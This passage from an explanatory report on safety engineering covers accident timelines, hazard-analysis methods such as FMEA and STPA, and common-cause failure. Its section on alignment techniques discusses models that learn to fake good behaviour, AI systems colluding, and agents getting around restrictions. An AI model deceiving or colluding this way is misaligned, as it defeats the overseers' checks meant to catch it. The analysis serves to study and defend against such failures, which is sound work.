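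After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted movements of the tail. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended relying less on pilots and more on removing hazards through design. It also asked regulators to reconsider how quickly a startled crew can respond to several alarms at once.

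### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car travelling at about 39 miles per hour killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a detailed timeline from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

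| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will not move |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
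| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| about 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

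Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe.

The company knew that people crossed roads this way. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. It effectively relied on the operator to handle the danger.

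The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident and found that its system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran this test itself and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent closed-track test also found that a standard Volvo would avoid the collision or slow down a lot. After the accident, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together.

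In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars. The NTSB points out that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer.

This operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. Uber knew that operators got distracted, because in the previous year it had caught 18 others breaking its rule against using phones, and had retrained nine and dismissed nine. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but Uber had not arranged for anyone to check the recordings regularly, and supervisors rarely did.

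The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, so her distraction mattered. But Uber had made one person's attention the main protection against software it expected to make mistakes.

### What accident studies can and cannot show

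A single accident can prove that a mechanism is possible. Comparing the Therac-25 with the Therac-20 provides especially strong evidence, because both machines had the same software error, but only the Therac-25, which lacked the Therac-20's protective circuits, injured anyone.

Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually know about the hazards behind such disasters but fail to act on them for organisational, political or economic reasons. The four cases support this better if "hazard" means the general danger than if it means the exact sequence of events that led to the loss. Radiation physicists knew that a misplaced turntable could kill, but there is no evidence that anyone knew about the eight-second typing error before the Tyler accidents. The cases therefore don't rule out the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some failures arise from combinations of events nobody could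 have foreseen.

These cases are also famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often people ignore a warning and nothing happens. Suppose that ten risky projects end in disaster, each after a serious warning. If engineers gave such warnings on 20 projects in total, half of the warnings came true. If they gave them on 2,000, only 1 in 200 did. The accident reports on the ten disasters would look the same either way, so managers cannot learn the odds from them alone. Even odds of 1 in 200 might justify stopping if a disaster would kill many people and a delay would do little harm, as with waiting for warmer weather at *Challenger*'s launch site.

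The discussion before *Challenger*'s launch had a similar problem. The engineers and managers looked mainly at earlier flights with damaged rings, saw damage on both warm and cold days, and found no clear pattern. The pattern became much clearer when the presidential commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with ring temperatures of 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

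The certification process that approved MCAS on the 737 MAX had also helped to produce airliners that averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. That record doesn't excuse the approval, but studying only the two 737 MAX crashes would give a poor idea of how well certification usually works.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told how a historical event had ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who were not told did, even when asked to ignore what they knew. An engineer's question about a single sensor is easy to pick out after two crashes, but at the time it was one of many questions about a new aircraft. The Tempe timeline can mislead in the same way. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was still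 coming out of a curve, and the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have seen her yet.

A designer deciding whether to remove an interlock can learn a lot from one well-documented death, but a manager deciding how many warnings it should take to stop a launch also needs records of warnings that turned out to be harmless. Accident investigators rarely have reason to collect those records.

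## How can designers find dangerous failures before they happen?

The company that built the Therac-25 analyzed the machine's safety before it hurt anyone, but left out programming errors. Other hazard analyses can fail in the same way, because analysts mostly find what their method prompts them to look for. FMEA focuses on broken parts. Fault tree analysis starts from a loss and works back to its causes, and the newer STPA focuses on commands and feedback.

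### Starting with the parts

To carry out an FMEA, analysts list the parts of a system and what each one does. For each part, they record how it could fail, why it might fail, and how the failure would affect first the neighbouring parts and then the whole system. They also record how anyone would notice the failure and what the designers should change.

For example, a worn rubber seal in an aircraft's brakes might let fluid leak from one channel to another. Pressure would fall in the hose to the left brake, and after landing the aircraft would slow poorly and drift to one side. A computer that tests the brakes every minute would report the low pressure. The analysts might still decide that one bad seal should not be able to disable a brake, and ask for independent hydraulic channels.

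This is laborious, but it makes somebody think about every part, and it is good at finding faults that could cause a loss on their own. It also produces more entries than most teams can deal with at once, so many teams score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time). They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and start with the highest.

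| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, rare, easy to notice | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Minor, fairly common, harder to notice | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

A team working down this list would fix the minor problem first and might run out of time or money before it reached the one that could kill people.

The arithmetic does not justify that order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has measured it to be two and a half times worse. If the top level of the scale were labelled 30 instead of 10, the levels would still be in the same order, but the catastrophic failure would score 120 and move to the top of the list. In 2019 American and German car-industry bodies replaced the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight. A team can also review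 every catastrophic failure mode, whatever its score.

Another weakness is that analysts usually consider one failure at a time and assume that every input to the part, including software commands, is correct. This keeps the work manageable, but it excludes bad commands and combinations of faults.

### Starting with the loss

Fault tree analysis deals better with combinations of failures. Analysts put a loss or a dangerous event at the top of a diagram and ask what could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The analysts continue downwards until they reach events whose likelihood they can estimate.

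Suppose that a chemical tank overflows if its inlet valve sticks open and its emergency shut-off does not work. The shut-off does not work if its level sensor fails or its own valve jams. The tree has three basic events:

overflow = inlet valve sticks AND (sensor fails OR shut-off valve jams)

If the chances of these events in a given year are 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the calculation is:

- chance that the shut-off does not work = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 0.0494
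- chance of an overflow = 0.01 × 0.0494 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

The tree also shows which pairs of the three events can cause an overflow, and that no single event can. But multiplying the chances is valid only if the events are independent. If a hard frost jammed both valves once in 200 years, frost alone would make the chance of an overflow ten times the figure calculated from the tree.

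### When every part works

Both methods can miss accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Leveson and Thomas explain that the leg sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software was running early to spread the load on the processor, so it treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

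An FMEA of the sensors would have covered broken sensors, but these had not broken. An analyst drawing a fault tree could have added a box for the software mistaking the unfolding of the legs for a landing. But the analyst would have had to think of that possibility first, and searching for failures gives little help with that.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a different model of accidents in the early 2000s. In her model, safety is a matter of control, and an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits. They may fail because a part broke, a command was wrong or information never arrived. A controller can be a thermostat, a pilot, a company or a regulator, and each must meet Ashby's four conditions for control.

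Leveson and Thomas describe a university flight simulator in Graz, Austria, whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not show this. Without that feedback, pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. The best repair was to the software, but someone looking only at the parts might have bought stronger pedals or told the pilots to be gentler.

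### The four steps of STPA

STPA turns this model into a procedure:

1. Name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up.
3. Take each command and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen, and change the design to prevent it.

Analysts look for four kinds of unsafe command. The table applies them to an example from vanHoudt and Thomas's *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, in which a program shuts down an aircraft engine that sticks at high thrust on the ground.

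| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The pilots abandon a take-off, and the program does not shut down a stuck engine |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The program shuts down an engine in flight |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program shuts down a stuck engine only after the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the runway |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The program withdraws the command before the engine has shut down |

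In the last step, analysts check four places where control can go wrong. The controller may make a bad decision despite good information, or its information may be wrong, late or missing. A correct command may also fail to arrive, or arrive and have no effect.

The program might shut down a healthy engine in flight. It identifies a stuck engine by comparing the thrust the pilots asked for with the thrust the engine is producing. An engine takes time to slow down, so pilots who pull the levers back quickly could briefly produce the same readings as a stuck engine. If the program also receives incorrect data showing that the aircraft is on the ground, it will issue the shutdown command exactly as designed.

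### Google's quota outage

Google's reliability engineers give a software example in their USENIX article. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and an automatic tool called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer is more dangerous when it is running than when it crashes, but an FMEA of it might have been reassuring, because after a crash quotas stay as they are and Google wastes some computing power.

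In STPA terms, the loss is an outage and the hazard is a service with less quota than it needs. The rightsizer's command to reduce a quota is unsafe if the new quota is below what the service actually needs. The engineers then looked for reasons this might happen and singled out the usage figures, which came from several data collectors and some complicated calculations. If a figure was too low, the rightsizer would reliably cut the quota to match.

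That happened to a critical service in 2021. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus describes what is evidently the same case in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* and gives the delay as 30 days. Some indicators showed that the cut was coming, but no engineer was monitoring them.

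For those weeks the service was in a hazardous state while its users noticed nothing wrong, and one message to the right engineer could have been enough to get the hazard removed. STPA's supporters prefer to search for hazards as well as failures because a hazard may last long enough for someone to notice and remove it, whereas the final failure may leave no time to act.

The USENIX article gives no date for the analysis, so the case does not show that STPA predicted the outage. The case does fit the engineers' wider finding that people at Google often understand feedback paths less well than command paths. The engineers report finding hundreds of scenarios in which something could go wrong in some of Google's most complex systems, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks. Most of these scenarios might never have happened, so the total does not show how many outages Google avoided.

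### What Google's engineers have said since

Google has kept using STPA. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) mentions that Google has analyzed dozens of critical internal systems with it and a companion method for studying past incidents.

Their most detailed example is a system for copying road closures from an outside supplier into Google Maps. It compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent only the differences to Maps. If it failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no difference, so it would never try again, and Maps might direct drivers onto a road closed for a parade. The designers had relied on what the system had been told to do instead of what it had done, which is the mistake Wiener warned about with his lift door. The revised design added feedback about which closures Maps contained.

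*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) presents this as a case in which no component failed. That description slightly favors STPA, because the trouble begins with a failed attempt to add a closure. An FMEA could have found the flaw if an analyst had traced the effects of that failure to the next comparison.

In a 2025 episode of The Prodcast, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that the team found about three problems in the first hour and a half. The five engineers eventually found seven design flaws in about 27 hours of combined work. That total includes fixing the flaws, which was quick because nobody had built the system yet. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) puts the total at 26 hours and adds that the design had already been approved.

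Snover says Google's analysts often find broken feedback. The next most common problem is that nobody answers when they ask what a system's goal is. Google's engineers have also relaxed the method. They usually do only about 20 per cent of a full STPA, because by then they have found so much to fix. They assess scenarios by how many ways each could arise and how much it would cost to prevent, and avoid ranking them by probability, which is hard to estimate without many past cases. Snover thinks the stricter MIT version suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers better than commercial software.

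Thomas and colleagues also say that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. These cases are better evidence that STPA can predict failures than analyses made after an outage. But they also mean that Google knew about these flaws and still had the outages, so a hazard analysis prevents failures only if someone acts on its findings.

All these accounts come from people who teach or promote the method. The accounts do not include a count of the outages STPA missed, or a comparison with an ordinary design review given the same 27 hours.

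### The evidence from aviation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more formal test, sponsored by the FAA. About 20 FAA experts took part, along with specialists from NASA, the UN's aviation agency and the European and Brazilian regulators. More than 80 per cent of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. The organisers then compared the STPA results with the earlier analyses and with in-service problems that neither group of analysts had known about.

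The participants found flaws that the earlier teams had missed. vanHoudt and Thomas list three in certified engine controls, each of which could shut down both engines. One needed two faults together, and another needed a single fault that affected several programs. The third needed no fault, only a pilot moving the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. Aircraft had already lost both engines because of flaws like these in 2016 and 2018, without an accident. The 2018 aircraft landed but got stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not find the problem, since no component had failed.

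An earlier analysis provides more direct evidence that STPA can find dangerous failures before they happen. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, Rolls-Royce reported in 2014 on applying STPA to an engine control system that had already passed the standard reviews and two years of flight tests. The analysis identified 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. The later double shutdowns occurred on other aircraft, in systems built for the same purpose, and Thomas and Van Houdt say they happened exactly as the analysis had predicted.

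At the end of the FAA project, every participant said that STPA offered a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. When asked whether it would have caught the problems with the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 69 per cent said yes, 6 per cent said no and 25 per cent gave no answer. These percentages fit a group of 16 people, which would mean eleven, one and four. Some participants had missed part of the 737 MAX discussion because it ran over time.

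The survey is weaker evidence than the flaws the participants found. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the participants answered just after a course in the method. They spoke for themselves, not their agencies, and nobody tried STPA on a full certification project. The flaws are imperfect evidence too, because a second team looking at an old design may find something new whatever method it uses. The organisers compared the participants' work with existing analyses, instead of having another group repeat the standard methods.

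One comparison in Thomas and Van Houdt's appendix addresses this objection. In a 2020 MIT study, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to the same cooling system without knowing about its real incidents. Only STPA revealed the design flaws behind those incidents. Thomas also presented that study, so a repeat by people with no stake in the result would be more useful than another survey.

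### The 737 MAX with hindsight

*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) explains how an unsafe assumption about MCAS got through the 737 MAX's safety assessment. The standards let analysts assume that crews would follow documented procedures. Assumptions about the crew's response determined how severe a failure seemed, which affected how much protection the designers built in.

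The assessment recorded an assumption that pilots would recognise continuous, unwanted nose-down movements of the tail and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. This depended on a second, unwritten assumption that a faulty MCAS activation would always look continuous. But MCAS moved the tail by a limited amount, and after pilots countered it with switches, it waited five seconds before it could move the tail again. The procedure described a movement that "occurs continuously", so a crew could reasonably have thought they had a different problem.

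Rose points out that analysts normally list an assumption because they have some doubt about it. Such a list cannot help with assumptions that nobody has noticed making. The aircraft's fault trees included physical causes of bad sensor data, such as a failed vane or a heater without power, but these could not show how the crew would interpret what happened next.

The slides accompany Lopes Rose's MIT thesis, which Leveson supervised. Lopes Rose applied STPA to the same systems and found that it helped to test assumptions about pilots, uncover new ones and assess the dangers of intended behaviour. This shows that STPA can represent the problem, but a team at Boeing in 2015 might not have found it without accident reports to guide them.

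### What the search costs, and what it cannot prove

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, in much less time and for much less money. But learning STPA takes substantial training, which Thomas (2024) puts at about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. Thomas and Van Houdt add that a team typically needs an expert facilitator, and that becoming one usually takes years of experience leading large projects.

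Google's three-day STPA workshop filled up within days, but Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered came. Most who attended enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. In aviation, manufacturers also have a commercial reason to avoid new methods of hazard analysis. If a new method uncovers new hazards, telling the regulator may delay certification, while a competitor using the standard method doesn't face that risk.

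A more basic objection is that no method can prove its list of dangers is complete. Klein and colleagues describe STPA's output as a "comprehensive list" of the ways a system can have a loss.

 

The four kinds of unsafe command cover every case in one sense, since a command is either given or withheld, and has a time and a duration. But analysts still have to think of the circumstances that make a command unsafe, and those have no natural end. They can also leave a controller off the diagram or a loss off the list at the start. Google usually does a fifth of the analysis, which may be a sensible use of engineers' time but cannot produce a comprehensive list.

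Thomas and Van Houdt summarise a 2022 case from Boeing, which had a system that moved an aircraft's control surfaces automatically during flight tests. Boeing's chief pilot wanted proof that the team had considered "all the ways this thing can go wrong". The team used STPA and found many new scenarios, even though Boeing had already used the system for similar tests. The team then changed the software and procedures, which made the tests safer but did not prove that it had considered every possible failure. Finding so many new dangers in a familiar system is a reason to suspect that there are more.

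Two teams that look for hazards separately can estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it also found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five. This estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams do not tend to miss the same ones. In practice, a hazard that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other, so the number missed is probably higher. Designers therefore need some protection against hazards on neither list.

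## How can a system be built so that its failures stay small?

Some safeguards work even against causes nobody anticipated, because they limit how much damage any failure can do. A tank that holds ten kilograms of poison cannot leak more than ten, whatever goes wrong. Safety engineers therefore prefer to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they try to make the failure harmless, then to contain the damage. They rely on detecting the failure and recovering from it only as a last resort.

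### From removing the hazard to recovering from it

In a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for removing hazards. Designers had usually accepted whatever quantity of dangerous material a process called for and added equipment to control it, but Kletz asked whether they needed so much.

In 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Kletz points out in *Inherently Safer Plants* that storing this chemical was convenient but not essential. The plant made it only to turn it into something else, and could have used it as fast as it was produced. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Many companies drastically cut their stocks of such chemicals after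 the disaster.

Kletz also gives an example of a harmless failure. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid, but a stuck valve could add too much. If they use carbon dioxide instead, the excess does not dissolve, so a stuck valve cannot overdose the water.

A chemical engineer can contain a failure by running a reaction in a long, thin tube instead of a large vessel. If the tube breaks, its narrow bore limits the leak, and an operator can stop the flow by closing a valve. In theory, a tube five centimetres wide could still carry 20,000 tonnes a year.

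Computer memory is a simple example of detection and recovery. Many servers store a few extra bits with each piece of data. If one bit flips by accident, the hardware uses the extra bits to identify it and flips it back. If two flip, the hardware can usually report the error but not repair it.

Kletz uses fire protection to show why the order matters. Someone or something has to turn on a water spray, and its valves may not open. Insulation works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or maintenance workers can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that cannot burn avoids both problems. Hendershot, in the chemical engineers' magazine CEP (2012), calls these three approaches active, passive and inherent, and adds a fourth, procedures that people must follow. He thinks a plant needs all four. The Volvo's emergency brakes at Tempe were an active safeguard, but they did not engage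 because Uber's system had switched them off.

Removing a hazard is often impossible because the dangerous property is also the useful one. Petrol, for example, works as fuel because it burns. Hendershot warns that a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. Companies may also be slow to adopt a safer design when one is available. Kletz describes a compact rotating machine that could halve the cost of distillation equipment and hold less dangerous liquid, but few companies used it. The saving was small compared with the cost of a whole project, and managers did not want to risk a delay for it.

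The same choices arise with AI agents. An agent without permission to delete a hospital's records cannot delete them by misunderstanding its task, although a capable agent might find a way around the restriction. But an agent used to clean up a database needs permission to delete data, and a model that can find security holes can help attackers as well as defenders.

### When there is no safe way to stop

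An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers have to make sure it can keep flying after equipment fails. Engineers call this *degraded operation*. A twin-engine airliner can fly to an airport on one engine. Modern Airbus aircraft also have reduced flight-control modes for when their computers lose reliable information. In these modes, the pilots can still steer, but the computers no longer prevent certain dangerous manoeuvres.

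A reduced mode can make people's jobs harder just when something has gone wrong. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The probes recovered within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

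A nuclear reactor still produces heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, at about 6 per cent of full power according to Kletz. Most water-cooled reactors need pumps to remove this heat. At Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, the core was only a little below the equipment that cooled it, and loops in the pipes trapped steam, so hot water could not circulate by itself. Kletz reports that with better layouts, natural circulation can remove heat equal to about 25 per cent of full power, which is more than enough to cool the reactor after a shutdown without a pump or human action.

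An AI agent that manages a company's network might also do harm by stopping suddenly. Its designers could instead take away only its power to make changes, so that it keeps reading data and raising alarms while a simpler program or a person takes over. That person would need practice, as the Air France pilots did.

### Why several safeguards can fail together

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can fail without causing a loss. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

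The main weakness of using several safeguards is *common-cause failure*, in which they fail for one shared reason. The Air France aircraft had three airspeed probes in case one failed, but ice crystals can affect all of them at once. A handbook from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes a simple way to calculate the effect, called the beta-factor model. The model divides each safeguard's failures into independent ones and ones whose cause disables the whole group.

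If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, that cause disables all three in 1 per cent of cases. The other 9 per cent of failures are independent:

chance that all three fail ≈ 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1 in 93

| Number of safeguards | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
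| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

Adding a fourth safeguard barely helps, and no number of safeguards can reduce the chance that they all fail below 1 in 100, even if the extra ones add no complications. Halving the shared failures would help much more, reducing the chance that all three safeguards fail to about 1 in 171.

The model is crude because a shared cause may disable two safeguards and leave the third working. The NRC's models include such cases, using figures calculated from records of past failures. AI developers have few comparable records, so they do not know whether the shared fraction for their safeguards is a hundredth, a tenth or a half.

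Engineers usually try to keep safeguards from failing together by making them different from one another. In software, they have tried having several teams write the same program independently, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

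In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They tested 48 programs, written with various models in three programming languages, on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake in geometry. They had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a certain size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

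Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. But much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average single program failed on about 173.

Language models share wrong answers as well as programming mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some questions may have had one very tempting wrong answer, but the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. A model used to grade the others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it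 marked shared mistakes as correct.

Developers who use one model to check another risk having both miss the same flaw. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses this risk in software that AI writes, defends and tests. A model that tends to introduce a certain flaw may also tend to miss it when reviewing the code, and never write a test for it.

### Do alignment techniques fail for the same reasons?

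Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system do what people want. Developers increasingly describe their use of several techniques as defence in depth, so it is important to know whether the techniques fail under the same conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) made a first attempt to find out, using published research and their own reasoning to judge which of seven techniques would fail under each of seven possible failure conditions.

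The conditions were:

- developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general
- judging work is not much easier than doing it
- lessons from training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
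|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a human picks the winner | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
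| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A human splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and training builds the combined skill into a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training methods, but Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could make all three fail. For example, a model that learned early to fake good behaviour could give the approved answers whether a person, another AI or a weaker supervisor was rating them. A developer that used all three techniques might have little more protection than one that used only the best one.

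Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first also fails, both fail together 5 per cent of the time. If the second instead fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, both fail together only 2 per cent of the time.

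They want more work on combining debate with representation engineering, because only one of the seven conditions, dangerous carry-over from training, may cause both to fail. That condition threatens every technique in the study except Scientist AI, so they also recommend more research on how training carries over. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI, since private companies are unlikely to accept a method that could put them behind their competitors.

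The study's table covers each condition separately, which makes the combination of debate and representation engineering look safer than it may be. If models learned early to deceive and also colluded, both techniques could fail. Dung and Mai also don't estimate how likely any failure is, so nobody can put their results into the beta-factor model. They call the analysis exploratory, and it has some inconsistencies. Their table shows iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text describes both as risks. They also leave out monitoring and testing, which may fail for different reasons than training does.

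### What guardrails can and cannot do

A safeguard outside the model may be less likely to share its weaknesses. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers cannot currently understand AI models well enough to rule out faults inside them. It recommends surrounding a model with simpler systems, called guards, that check what it does. For example, an AI could plan a drone's route while an ordinary program rejects any command that would take the drone outside a permitted area.

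This works well when engineers can define the forbidden action and measure when it is about to happen. A guard for a self-driving car is harder to build because it has to recognise pedestrians. It will probably need machine learning for that, and may then miss the same pedestrian that the car's main system misses. Wiener's objection to fail-safe devices also applies, since someone has to know about a danger to write a rule against it.

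People often call all these protections "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an announcement of a paper on AI guardrails, raises the possibility that this idea is too simple, and the question of how safety engineering could make it more specific. One possible answer comes from crash-test standards for roadside barriers, which specify the weight, speed and angle of the vehicle a barrier must stop. A comparable standard for a chatbot's filter would specify which requests it must block, how many it may miss, and how determined an attacker it must withstand.

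A filter that met such a standard could stop many requests for dangerous instructions. It would be much less useful against bad medical advice that looks like good advice, or against an agent that does damage through steps that each look harmless.

### When a change reaches every machine at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent computers running its software a small file of new instructions for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program that checked the file was designed for 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers received only 20. When that program tried to use the twenty-first, it read memory outside its limits and crashed Windows.

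Windows computers that received CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed again each time they restarted. More than 8 million were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. It took ten days to get about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running the software back online. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

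CrowdStrike had released four similar files that spring without trouble, and it lists this record among its reasons for trusting the new file. But none of the earlier files had required the program to read the twenty-first piece of information.

The standard defence is *staged release*, in which a company sends a change to a small share of machines, checks them, and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled about 80,000 and could have spared the rest. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

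Companies often combine staged release with *automatic rollback*, which restores the previous version if the new one causes errors. Rollback works only if the machine is healthy enough to receive the old version, as CrowdStrike's outage showed. Waiting between stages helps only if there is a working way to report problems, which Google's quota tool lacked.

Staging has a drawback, especially in security, because the machines updated last remain exposed to attack for longer. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had staged its software releases but could send new settings worldwide within seconds. Faulty changes to settings caused two outages in late 2025. The first, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). The second, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28 per cent of the applications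 behind its network. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare then decided to release settings gradually too, with checks along the way. Cloudflare had finished this work by May 2026 and says it would have prevented both outages.

Companies also need to know whether their backups will work. In *chaos engineering*, engineers deliberately break parts of a live system to find out. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Engineers who run these tests predict what will happen, limit how many customers the test can affect, and stop it if the damage spreads.

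### Hosted models and downloadable weights

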